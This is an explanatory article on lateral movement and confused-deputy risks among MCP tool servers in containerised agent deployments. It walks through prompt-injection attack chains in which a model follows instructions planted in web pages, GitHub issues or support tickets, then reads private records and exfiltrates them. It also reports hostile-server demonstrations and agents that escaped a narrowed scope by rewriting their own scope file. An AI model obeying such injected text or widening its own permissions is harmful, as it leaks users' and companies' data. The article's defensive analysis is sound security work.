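# Lateral movement between exposed and internal tool servers in containerised language-model deployments

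## Tool servers, containers and the networks they share

Lateral movement means going from a first compromised component to others in the same system. For example, an intruder who breaks into a company's public website is usually more interested in the database behind it. This can also happen in systems built around language models, where a model working as an agent carries out a task in several steps by calling tool servers. These are programs that offer functions for a model to call, such as reading a page or querying a database. A company may run many of them on one network. An attacker who can influence the server that reads the open web may then be able to reach the server that holds private data.

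Most agents call tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024.

### One tool call, from request to context

The official Model Context Protocol (2026) overview describes a call as involving a host, a client and a server. The host is the application, such as a desktop chat program or a code editor, that runs the language model and decides which tool servers to connect to. Inside the host, a separate client for each server holds the connection and sends the model's calls to that server. The server is the program that offers the tools, wherever it runs.

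Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a customer's postal address on the customer's website and check it against the company's own record. Before the request arrives, each client has normally fetched its server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, plain-language description and input schema. The host merges these lists into one registry. The call then runs as follows.

1. The host assembles the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it chooses its next action. At this point that means the standing instructions, the tool definitions, any earlier conversation and the user's request.
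2. The model's output names a tool on the page reader and gives the website's address as the argument.
3. The host intercepts that output and passes it to the page reader's client, which sends the server a structured message.
4. The page reader fetches the page and returns its text.
5. The host adds the text to the conversation and sends the whole of it, now longer, to the model.
6. The model's next output names a tool on the customer-records server, and the cycle repeats. The context now holds the web page and the customer record together.

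Hosts resend everything because the services that run the models generally keep nothing between requests. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, modified an open-source host called Cline to log this traffic, and wrote the length of the context at turn N as

L(N) = S(N) + H(N) + p(N),

where S is the system prompt with its tool definitions, p(N) is the newest input, and H(N), the history, is the sum of p(i) + o(i) over all earlier turns, o(i) being the model's output at turn i. The term to look at is p. It stands for a user's prompt or for a tool's result, whichever the host supplied at that turn. A stranger's web page therefore enters the context by the same slot as the user's instruction, and it stays in H for every turn that follows. Hosts can label a tool result as a tool result, but the label is just more of the context.

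Input also far exceeds output in volume. In tests that finished in May 2025, the average request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a current Anthropic model, used 27,268 input tokens (word fragments) and 271 output tokens, a ratio of about 100 to 1.

Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the full history stays with the host. The page reader therefore does not receive the customer record unless the model's output sends it there. However, these principles do not separate the servers' results once they are in the model's context, and the protocol does not cover how a host manages that context.

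### Child processes and network services

A client can reach its server in two standard ways. The first is stdio (standard input and output), in which the client launches the server as a child process. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the two then exchange messages, one per line, over the streams that the operating system gives every process. Such a server typically has a single client, and it needs no network port, so other programs on the network have nothing to connect to. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, place the server inside the same trust boundary as the host. Operators often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables. By default, according to Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, the protocol's official Python library passes on to the child process only the environment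 variables that its developers consider safe.

The alternative is HTTP, where the server runs as an independent process, listens at an address and can answer many clients. As Zhou and colleagues point out, it is an ordinary network service and needs the same authentication and access control as any web application.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* sets three security rules for tool servers, and containers weaken the protection they give. A server that runs locally *should* listen only on localhost, the address by which a machine reaches itself. Servers *should* authenticate all connections, and they *must* check the Origin header, in which a browser reports the site that a request comes from. The only mandatory rule, the Origin check, guards against malicious websites that work through somebody's browser, but a program in a neighbouring container can leave the header out. Each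 container ordinarily has its own localhost, so a server that listened only there would be unreachable from the host as well as from other containers. It therefore has to listen on the shared network, where its remaining protection is authentication, which the specification recommends but does not require.

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the revision of 28 July 2026 removed the protocol's sessions and opening handshake and tightened its authorization rules. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. If a server requires no credentials, one well-formed request from anywhere on the network is enough to run a tool.

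### Containers and published ports

A container is a process, or a small group of them, that the operating system walls off from the rest of the machine, with its own files and usually its own network address. Operators like them for tool servers because each container brings its own software libraries and because limits on it are easy to set. Docker, the company whose software made containers common, offers a gateway, a proxy between clients and tool servers, that runs the servers in containers. (Docker's manuals use "host" for the computer that runs the containers. That has nothing to do with an MCP host, and "the machine" avoids the clash.)

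Containers on one machine usually communicate over a bridge network, a network switch implemented in software. According to Docker's *Bridge network driver*, containers on the same bridge have unrestricted access to one another by default and can connect to the internet, but computers outside the machine and containers on other networks cannot reach them.

Most people encounter this through Compose, Docker's tool for starting several containers from one file. Unless the file specifies otherwise, Compose puts every service on a single bridge network and registers each service's name with an internal name server, as Docker's *Networking in Compose* explains. If the file has a service named `records`, a program in any other container can connect to it by that name without knowing its IP address. Docker's older default network, which a container joins when no network is specified, lacks this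 name lookup, but its containers can still reach each other by IP address.

A port is a number that identifies one listening program at an address, and publishing it makes the program reachable from outside the machine. In an example from the Compose manual, a database, `db`, listens on port 5432 inside its container, and the Compose file publishes that port as 8001 on the machine. Somebody outside connects to the machine at 8001, while the web application, `web`, connects to `db` at 5432. If the line that publishes 8001 is deleted, the outside connection fails, but the web application can still reach the database because it never used the published port.

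A connection from the internet arrives at the machine's own address, and the machine needs a forwarding rule to pass it to a container. Publishing a port creates that rule; without it, the firewall blocks the connection. A connection between two containers on the same bridge goes straight to the other container's address without needing a forwarding rule. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* confirms that outsiders cannot reach an unpublished port and that every port of a container is open to the other containers on its network.

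The same manual also warns that "publishing container ports is insecure by default", since a published port opens on all of the machine's addresses unless the operator specifies one. The common advice to leave internal services unpublished is good because it keeps the internet out, but it does not protect those services from other containers on the same network.

Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, is even more open by default. It groups containers into pods, each made up of one or more containers that share a network address. According to Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking*, every pod can communicate with every other pod in the cluster, even on a different machine, unless someone has deliberately divided the network. Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, in the documentation for version 1.36, states that all connections into and out of a pod are allowed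 where no policy exists. Because pods are created and removed over time, operators place a "Service" with a stable name and address in front of them. According to Google Cloud's *Understand Kubernetes Services*, the default type gives internal clients an internal address, so, like an unpublished port, it is reachable from inside but not from outside. Unlike separate Compose projects, which get separate networks by default, unrelated applications in one Kubernetes cluster can by default call each other's tool servers as soon as they start.

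### Two senses of "exposed"

Network engineers call a server exposed when it accepts connections from the internet. A server that feeds a language model can also be exposed in a second sense, because it returns text that outsiders wrote, as a web page reader does. A page reader may have no published port, or may run over stdio and have no port at all, so a scan of the company's addresses would not find it. Yet anyone who can publish a web page can put text into its output, and so into the model's context.

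A server can also accept connections from the internet without returning text written by outsiders, for example when it takes calls from business partners and answers with a number from the company's own database. An exposed server is therefore one that accepts connections from the internet, returns text written by outsiders, or does both, and it is worth checking which applies.

An internal server is one meant to be reached only from inside the deployment, but its configuration may allow outside access. Zhou and colleagues inspected a random selection of servers that offered their tools to the internet without authentication. Most looked like tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer-records server that its operators had intended for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

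A customer-records server can also be exposed in the second sense, because such systems often store messages that customers wrote. When it returns those messages, it passes outsiders' text to the model, wherever it sits on the network.

### The example deployment

The examples that follow use a hypothetical deployment with three exposed tool servers and five internal ones on a single host. Each server uses HTTP and runs in its own container, and all the containers share one network with default settings. Staff write all the content on the internal servers. Servers with the same exposure and sensitivity form a tier, so this deployment has an exposed tier and an internal tier.

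| Server | Tier | Accepts connections from the internet | Returns outsiders' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page reader | Exposed | No | Yes |
| Support-mailbox reader | Exposed | No | Yes |
| Order-status server for partners | Exposed | Yes | No |
| Customer-records server | Internal | No | No |
| Billing server | Internal | No | No |
| Staff-documents server | Internal | No | No |
| Source-code server | Internal | No | No |
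| Outgoing-email server | Internal | No | No |

Three kinds of connection matter here:

- **Host to exposed.** There are three of these, and the agent needs them to read pages and mail and to look up orders.
- **Host to internal.** There are five, and the agent needs these as well.
- **Exposed to internal.** Each of the three exposed servers can reach each of the five internal ones, which makes fifteen pairs. No task uses any of them. They exist because the network allows whatever nobody has forbidden.

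Nine containers make 36 possible pairs in all (the other 13 link servers within a tier), and the agent's work uses eight.

An attacker who starts at the page reader and wants the customer records has two ways to reach them. One is prompt injection through the model's context, in which the attacker places text where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker puts this text in a web page, the page reader fetches and returns the page, and the host adds it to the context. If the model follows the text, it next outputs a call to the customer-records server, which the host delivers like any other. The first compromised component is the agent's own run of work, not the page reader, and every message travels over a connection that the agent legitimately needs. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes both tool results and the contents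 of data files among the carriers for such instructions. The paper's attacker is the author of a malicious server, which is a stronger position than controlling a web page, but an uncompromised page reader that returns a hostile page puts the same text into the model's context.

The other way is over the network and does not involve the model. The attacker gets the page reader to open a connection to the customer-records server, either by running code inside the page reader's container or by controlling the address it sends a request to. Running the page reader over stdio would make it harder to call, because it would have no port of its own, but it could still call other servers if its container stayed on the shared network. Whether the attacker then gets anything from the customer-records server depends on whether that server requires credentials. The host's log of tool calls will not include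 the exchange, because it did not pass through a client.

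## The confused deputy, from compilers to language models

Neither route requires the attacker to have permission to read the customer records. The attacker only needs to influence a program that has it. A program is called a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority induces it to use that authority for them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of how a timesharing company lost its billing data.

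### The compiler and the billing file

The accident happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It involved a compiler that Tymshare kept in a directory called SYSX.

1. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Its programmers meant it to rely on the customer's permissions when it wrote that file, but it had no way to tell the operating system so.
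2. Tymshare's staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler record them in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To make this possible they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
3. The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the billing information.
4. A customer came to know that name and supplied it as the name of the debugging file.
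5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and opened it.
6. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Every check worked correctly. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to (SYSX)BILL, but nothing checked whether the customer, who had chosen the file, also had permission.

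Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people were entitled to write in it. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files open, and somebody would have to add a check for each new one. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. A request for (SYSX)BILL under the customer's authority would then have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files needed protecting too. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen ANDs and ORs.

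Hardy dates the fault to the moment the staff granted the compiler its license. The debugging code was correct until then, and nobody changed it afterwards. The same can happen to a tool server. A page reader that fetches any address it receives may be harmless on its own and become dangerous when an operator attaches its container to a network with a database on it.

### Names, access lists and capabilities

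The permissions in Hardy's case fit in a small table, which computer scientists call an access matrix.

| | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL | Customer's own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | None | None | Write |
| Compiler, running for the customer | Write, by license | Write, by license | Write, on the customer's behalf |

An access-control list is a column of this table, stored with the file, and lists who may use the file. A capability list is a row, stored with the program, and lists what the program may use. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argued that the two differ in how a program refers to a file, although they seem to hold the same information and many textbooks treated them as equivalent. Under access-control lists, the program gives the file's name, which anybody can know, and the system looks up the permission separately. A capability points from the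 program to the file, so it can serve as both the reference and the permission.

Looking up permission separately produces what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, authority that is "exercised, but not selected" by its user. They compare it to a door without a key that opens whenever somebody worthy walks up to it. The compiler's request to open a file contained only a name, with no field to indicate that the file was for the customer's output and should open only if the customer could open it.

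With capabilities, the customer would pass the compiler an unforgeable reference to the output file that also grants permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a second capability, for (SYSX)STAT, and use it to write the statistics. A customer with no access to (SYSX)BILL would have no capability for it to pass, so knowing the file's name would not help.

Ordinary Unix systems can do something close to this with file descriptors, the numbers a running program uses to refer to open files. In the version UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* teaches, a small launcher with little authority of its own opens the debugging file and passes the open descriptor to the compiler. If the customer names the billing file, the launcher fails to open it, so the compiler receives no descriptor to write to.

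Miller and colleagues point out that a program that uses capabilities is still at risk if it tries each one it holds until one works. In Hardy's case, the compiler would still have to keep its two capabilities apart, and if it mixed them up, it could write debugging output over the statistics. However badly the compiler was written, it could not overwrite the billing file, because it would hold no capability for that file.

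### Two deputies in the example deployment

Suppose the five internal servers in the example deployment require credentials, and the operator has stored each credential with the matching client. Each client has one connection, but the model's output determines which of the eight clients is used, so together they act as one deputy with authority over both tiers. The employee directs this deputy by making a request, but anyone else whose text enters the context, such as a web page's author, can direct it too. The customer-records server then receives a correctly authenticated call from the right client, and nothing in the call shows whose text led to it.

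*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts this case in one line: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." A more formal test appears in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026). If R is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource, a confused deputy occurs when

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In the framework's example, a user who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent with access to it to look up everyone's salary. This test would miss the attack through the web page because the employee and the agent are both allowed to read customer records, so both pairs are in R. The page's author does not have permission, but never logged in and is not included in the test.

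The exposed server is a different kind of deputy. The page reader has no credential for the customer-records server, only a position on the same network. If an internal server accepts calls without credentials, that position is all the authority a caller needs. This authority is ambient because the page reader uses it with every connection it opens, without selecting it.

Anyone who can influence which address the page reader fetches can control where it sends requests. That could be the employee or, if the page reader follows redirects, a website that replies with one. Making a server send a request to an address of the attacker's choosing is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that forwards a request without preserving where it came from, and so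 appears to be its source. The customer-records server would receive a connection from the page reader, with nothing to identify the person behind it. The Model Context Protocol's own documents use "confused deputy" for a narrower flaw, in servers that act as proxies for the authorization standard OAuth. An attacker who runs code inside the page reader's container doesn't need to trick the page reader, because they can use its network position directly.

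An attacker can also use both deputies, the model and the page reader, in sequence. Text on a web page leads the model to output a page-reader call with an internal address, and the page reader makes the forbidden connection. This does leave a trace in the host's log, as an ordinary-looking page read with an odd address.

Requiring credentials on the internal servers makes the page reader's network position much less useful to an attacker, but it does not stop attacks through the clients, which present valid credentials. Blocking connections from the exposed tier to the internal tier leaves the same gap, because the agent still needs the host's connections to the internal tier to do its work.

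### The stochastic deputy

The page reader is a conventional program. A programmer can make it refuse internal addresses, and can read and test the code that does so. The clients are conventional programs too, but a language model chooses what they do. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, give three conditions that make a deputy "stochastic":

1. It holds authority over more resources than the request in front of it needs, and it selects which of that authority to use.
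2. Its selection comes from a process with no guarantee of correctness. The same input may lead to different selections, and no proof ties the selection to what the requester is entitled to.
3. Instructions and data reach it over a single channel, so anybody who can place text where it reads can compete with the instructions of the person it works for.

Hardy's compiler met only the first condition. The "stochastic" in the name refers to the second, although randomness is the less important part of it. With randomness switched off, a model would give the same answer to the same context every time, but nobody could prove that its answers would be right in untested contexts. Testing can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 independent trials without a failure, the usual 95% upper bound is still about 1%.

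Baig and colleagues work on hotel-management software that many hotels share, each of them a "tenant" whose data the others must not see. Such software conventionally lets the caller name a tenant and checks whether the caller is entitled to it. Write E(p) for the set of tenants that a caller p is entitled to. The service returns the data of tenant t if t is in E(p), and otherwise refuses. This is sound as long as the caller's program code determines t, because an attacker would have to change the code or steal the credential to change t. When a model supplies t, it depends on everything in the context. One successful injection can then reach

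Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over all t in E(p).

The injection can reach everything the caller is entitled to access, whatever the task. If a manager is entitled to access three hotels with 400, 250 and 350 bookings and is working on the first, the task involves 400 bookings, but the injection can reach all 1,000 and pass the check on t each time.

The formula applies to the example deployment if servers replace tenants. The employee asked about one customer, but suppose the clients' credentials give access to 5,000 customer records, 8,000 invoices, 600 staff documents and 40 source-code repositories.

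| What the session's credentials open | Items within reach of one injection |
|---|---|
| All four internal servers that hold data | 13,640 |
| The customer-records server only | 5,000 |
| The one record the task needs | 1 |

The formula covers only reading, so the fifth internal server, which handles outgoing email, adds nothing to the count, although it may be the most useful server to an attacker who wants to extract data. The formula also gives an upper limit, since a successful injection does not necessarily collect everything.

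Even so, it shows why narrowing the permission is effective. If one hostile page in a hundred succeeds, cutting the number of reachable items from 13,640 to one lowers the largest possible expected loss per hostile page from about 136 items to 0.01. To match that without reducing the number of reachable items, a filter would have to bring the success rate below one in a million.

### Whether capabilities still work

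Baig and colleagues claim that the third condition "defeats the classical remedy". They argue that remedies for confused deputies, including passing an unforgeable reference (a capability), assume a deputy that can reason correctly about whose authority it is using. A language model cannot reliably tell an instruction from data, so on this view capabilities fail too.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that developers can eliminate the classical confused-deputy flaw but can only reduce the language-model version, because a model predicts the next token without handling data and instructions separately. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise finds that delimiters and role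 labels are useful but do not create a hard boundary.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the point a mathematical form. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, the two being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

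½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98 the observer is wrong 1% of the time. For single words the overlap is certain, because a word gets the same initial representation whoever wrote it. For the later representations, in which the model has taken the surrounding words into account, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and do not prove it. So the result rules out a guarantee for models that meet the assumption, but it leaves open how often a given model fails. It also excludes systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides whether a call may go ahead.

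That exclusion weakens the claim about capabilities. A capability helps a careful program use each permission only for its intended purpose, and a language model cannot be relied on to do that. But a capability system also limits what a careless program can reach, without requiring any reasoning from the program. A compiler that picked at random between its two capabilities whenever it wrote debugging output would spoil the statistics about half the time, but it would never touch the billing file.

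Baig and colleagues come close to conceding this later in the same paper, where they write that the classical capability response "maps precisely" onto their own remedy, which is to remove the tenant from the tool's parameters and take it from a signed credential. They guarantee that no sequence of calls gets outside the union in the formula. How much that protects depends on how small E(p) is when the session starts, so the reply to their claim works only if the model never has the wider permission, either in its context or through a tool that could fetch it. In their 373-trial experiment, twelve runs escaped a narrowed interface because the agent could rewrite the file that set its scope.

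Common agent software does not meet that condition by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three widely used toolkits for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call. (He calls this "capability gating", which has little to do with capabilities in Hardy's sense.) By default, none of them checked the values in a call against a policy before running it. In his demonstration, a fixed output standing in for a compromised model's contained a call to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and LangChain's normal code ran it. The account number here plays the same role as the file name in Hardy's case. A checker that Mellafe Zuvic built blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's list.

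The list has to come from outside the model. As he notes, if the model writes or extends its own permissions, the injection that corrupts the call can corrupt the permission too. In the address check, ordinary host code would have to obtain access to the one customer record before any web page arrived, perhaps by having the employee pick the customer from a menu. A menu is less convenient than typing a sentence, and for open-ended tasks nobody may know in advance which records the agent will need.

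*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a fuller version of this arrangement for MCP. The model proposes a call, and a separate program checks it against a written policy and issues a signed token for that action and resource. A gateway checks the token before passing on the call. In the banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. On two public collections of injection attacks, with 949 and 1,054 attacked tasks, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4. The agents completed nearly as many of their tasks under attack as they did without the system, with a difference of at most 4.18 percentage points. These results are strong, but Suresh and Gao wrote the policies for the benchmarks' own tools and ran each condition once. Writing the policy would be harder for an operator whose tasks are less well defined.

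They also found that narrow tokens were not enough. If the employee asks the agent to pay a bill, a token for one payment is legitimate, but injected text can still change the recipient. Rajani, Garg and Rezk had proved a general form of this in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They count a program as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every protected location, either the attacker cannot affect its contents or the attacker could have written them directly. Capabilities prevent attacks in which the attacker supplies the target, as in Hardy's case, but not those in which the deputy rightly holds the target and the attacker influences what it writes there. To prevent the latter, Rajani and colleagues track where each value came from and stop untrusted values from reaching protected locations.

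Suresh and Gao do much the same for selected arguments. Their system rejects a payment recipient that appears only in untrusted text and accepts one that the user also supplied. This works well for payments, where the user normally knows whom to pay, but less well when the task is to learn something from an outsider. If the employee asks the agent to correct the customer's record using the address on the customer's website, the new address comes only from untrusted text. A rule that protects the address field would block the update, but without the rule, whoever controls the page decides which address goes into the record.

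## Movement through the model's context

An attack through the model's context consists entirely of ordinary tool calls. In the example deployment, if an attacker has planted instructions on a customer's website, an employee can trigger the attack by asking the agent to check the customer's address there.

1. The model outputs a call to the page reader, an exposed server, and the page reader's client delivers it.
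2. The page reader returns the page, which contains an instruction as well as the address. The host adds all of it to the context.
3. The model follows the instruction and outputs a call to the customer-records server, an internal server, for records that the employee never mentioned.
4. The client for the customer-records server sends the call with its own valid credentials.
5. The customer-records server accepts the credentials and answers, and the host adds the records to the context.
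6. The model outputs another call to the page reader. The address in this call belongs to the attacker's website and has the records written into it, so the page reader hands them over by requesting the page.

The page reader and the customer-records server exchange no packets, so a firewall between them would have nothing to block, and the customer-records server would log only a permitted query.

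The host's log contains all three calls. However, *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, rates this kind of theft as hard to detect because each operation looks legitimate and only the pattern of data flow reveals the theft. The data may also leave in encoded form, and searching the outgoing calls for a customer's name would then find nothing.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) divides the attack among three systems: one that supplies the instruction, one that holds the data and one that sends the data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls the same combination of untrusted content, private data and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". A single server can fill more than one role. Here the page reader both supplies the instruction and sends the data out. The outgoing-email server could send it out instead, even though it belongs to the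 internal tier. An attacker who wants to change a record, for example to redirect a customer's invoices, doesn't need to send any data out and can stop at the internal call.

### When the server itself is hostile

The page reader in this example is uncompromised and returns what the page contains, so the attacker controls only that text. An attacker who controls a tool server, either by publishing it or by breaking into it, can control its tool descriptions as well as its results. The descriptions are in the context from the start, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to open a particular page. The attacker can also add a tool that sends data out.

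What a compromised server can do also depends on how it runs. A compromised stdio server may be able to read files on the host's machine without involving the model. A compromised server elsewhere on the network can steer the model and collect data, but it cannot directly run commands on the host's machine, according to *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments*, a report from the security vendor CYFIRMA.

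In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (July 2025) gave an early demonstration of the hostile-server attack. They added fewer than 25 lines of code to the weather server that Anthropic's documentation uses as a teaching example. The new code created a tool that sends data to a web address. It also created a prompt template, which is a ready-made instruction that a server can offer to users. The template presented the user's bank balance as helpful for weather advice (someone short of money might prefer the bus to a taxi). They then ran the weather server in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, alongside an ordinary tool server for the bank Monzo that had access to one author's own account.

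When the user asked for a forecast through the template, the model found the balance tool on the banking server and called it. It then called the weather server's new tool with the balance, £1,469.36, and the user's location. The tool posted both to a free website that displays whatever anyone sends it. The two servers never communicated directly, and the banking server worked as its developer intended. Croce and South needed less than two hours to set everything up.

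Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before every call, including the one that sent out the balance, and one of the experimenters, acting as the user, approved them all. The demonstration therefore shows that the route exists but doesn't measure how often it would succeed. A cautious user might well have wondered why a weather tool needed to send data to an unfamiliar address. But the protocol's documentation only recommends such prompts, and a host that omitted them would have made the calls without asking.

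*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes controlled experiments in which one compromised server offered a covert logging tool. Over 360 interactions, agents invoked this tool autonomously at a rate of 90.7%, and the compromised server captured all the banking operations that agents carried out through other servers.

An attack through a logging tool is easier than the six steps above because the attacker doesn't have to get the model to query the bank; users ask for that themselves. The model only has to report its activity to the tool, and the data leaves in the arguments of that call. Nothing in the call has to look like an order to steal, which may partly explain why the rate is so high.

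The paper derives a "weakest-link property" from these results: the confidentiality of everything an agent can access is bounded by the security of the least secure server connected to it. This is only an upper bound, and the actual position is usually worse. Suppose that each of the example deployment's eight servers has a 2% chance of falling to an attacker in a given year, independently of the others. The weakest link alone would suggest a risk of 2%, but the chance that at least one server falls is

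1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 15%,

and any one of them may be enough. The paper attributes the property to MCP's "shared-context architecture". Strictly speaking, it belongs to hosts that put every server's results in one context, as most do. A host that kept sessions separate would weaken it.

Operators can inspect a server before connecting it, but the server may change afterwards. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, cite the case of postmark-mcp, a published package that stayed clean through fifteen releases before an update in 2025 made it send the messages it processed to an unauthorized address. They model such a server with a switching point N. Its answer to call t is

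- r(t), the honest result, if t < N
- A(r(t)), an altered result, if t ≥ N.

A malicious tool server can return honest results until call N, so an inspection that ends before then won't reveal the attack. In tests, these attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average. A defence that learned each server's normal behaviour during the honest phase and checked later answers against it reduced the success rate to 42.7%.

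These percentages don't measure lateral movement. Each test agent was connected to a single server, and five of the nine attack types aimed only to make the agent's answer wrong or unavailable. A model that repeats a false share price from its only source has been misinformed but hasn't followed an injected instruction. Of the experiments with hostile servers, only the ICML paper's bears directly on movement between servers.

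### Hostile text from an honest server

Checking tool servers does not protect against malicious text from outsiders. The best-known case is an attack through GitHub's official tool server, which the security company Invariant Labs described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025). GitHub users can keep some repositories public and others private, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. In the demonstration, the attacker filed an issue that contained an injection. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, a new Anthropic model at the time, to look at the open issues.

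The model read the hostile issue, fetched material from the user's private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm individual calls by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

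In this attack, one server provided the untrusted text, the private data and the route for sending that data out. An operator who sorted servers into exposed and internal tiers could not place this one clearly in either, because it returns text written by strangers and also gives access to private code. The attacker crossed a boundary between two repositories behind the same server, where no network control applies.

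Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, because the server's code had no flaw. GitHub has since made two changes that narrow the attack. In August 2025, it began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories, to stop credentials from leaking through them (GitHub, 2025). This would not have protected the salary, which doesn't look like a password or an access key.

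The second change goes further. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced Lockdown mode, an optional setting that keeps the model from reading public content written by anyone without push access, the right to change the repository's code. Requesting a single issue by such an author returns an error, and lists of comments leave out that author's comments. This setting would have blocked the hostile issue. GitHub gives issue triage, the sorting of incoming bug reports, as an example of a workflow that an attacker could hijack. Lockdown mode removes that risk, but it also withholds most of the reports the agent is meant to sort, because outsiders write them.

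GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes a fault in lockdown mode itself. When one copy of the server handled several users over HTTP, it created a single permission checker with the first user's credentials and reused it for every later user. Much like Hardy's compiler, the check meant to keep out untrusted authors therefore used the wrong person's authority.

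In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (June 2025), Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger of the network-security company Cato Networks demonstrated a similar attack on Jira Service Management. The product lets outsiders submit support tickets for a company's staff to answer. The attacker submitted a ticket containing a prompt injection. When a support engineer used a model to process the ticket, the model acted with the engineer's permissions and wrote internal data back into the ticket, where the attacker could read it without ever connecting to Atlassian's tool server.

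Waizel and colleagues also outline a longer attack that they didn't carry out. An attacker who has taken over a business partner's email account submits a ticket that leads the model to add a malicious link to every open issue in the company's system, which staff trust. An employee follows the link the next day and malware installs on their computer. The attacker continues from there by conventional means, without further use of the model.

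Atlassian's response to this demonstration was weaker than GitHub's. It published a note to customers that names prompt injection and malicious servers among the risks and suggests precautions, such as giving the model minimal access and requiring human approval before any change. Willison found it unclear whether Atlassian had fixed anything, and doubted that it could, since he regards any server that combines all three ingredients as insecure by design. He recommended blocking exfiltration by requiring a person to confirm any reply that an attacker might see before the server posts it. This suits a support desk better than filtering incoming text, because staff have to read the tickets and can check replies before they go out.

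### Credentials that cross without an attacker

All of these attacks need an instruction from an outsider. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often sensitive data crossed a boundary without such an instruction. They connected models to eight benign tool servers, which gave access to resources including files, a database, a web browser and a command line, and assigned 147 tasks of the kind office staff might give an agent. They planted fake credentials, each a unique string, in the files, tables and pages. They counted a credential as having crossed if a string the model had read appeared in a later call that wrote to another place.

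A model told to copy everything in a directory has to include any passwords, so some crossings are part of the task. Li and colleagues therefore separated such tasks from those that asked for something derived from the data, such as a summary, report or script, which the model could have produced without the credentials. GPT-5.4 copied credentials in 51 of 63 runs of the first kind and in 39 of 288 runs (13.5%) of the second, where copying was a mistake. Five models made that mistake at very different rates.

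| Model | Runs with credentials copied by mistake | Runs with the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% | 92.2% |

The completion figures cover both types of task. MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks and also leaked the most, so an operator who chooses a model by how many tasks it completes could easily pick the one that leaks the most.

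The path the data took predicted leaks better than the choice of model did. GPT-5.4 copied credentials by mistake in 66.7% of runs when it moved information from the browser to a file, database or other local store, but in none when it moved information from one file to another. Li and colleagues suggest that the form of the data is responsible. A database query can leave out the password column, but a browser returns the whole page as one block of text, so the model would have to find the credentials and remove them.

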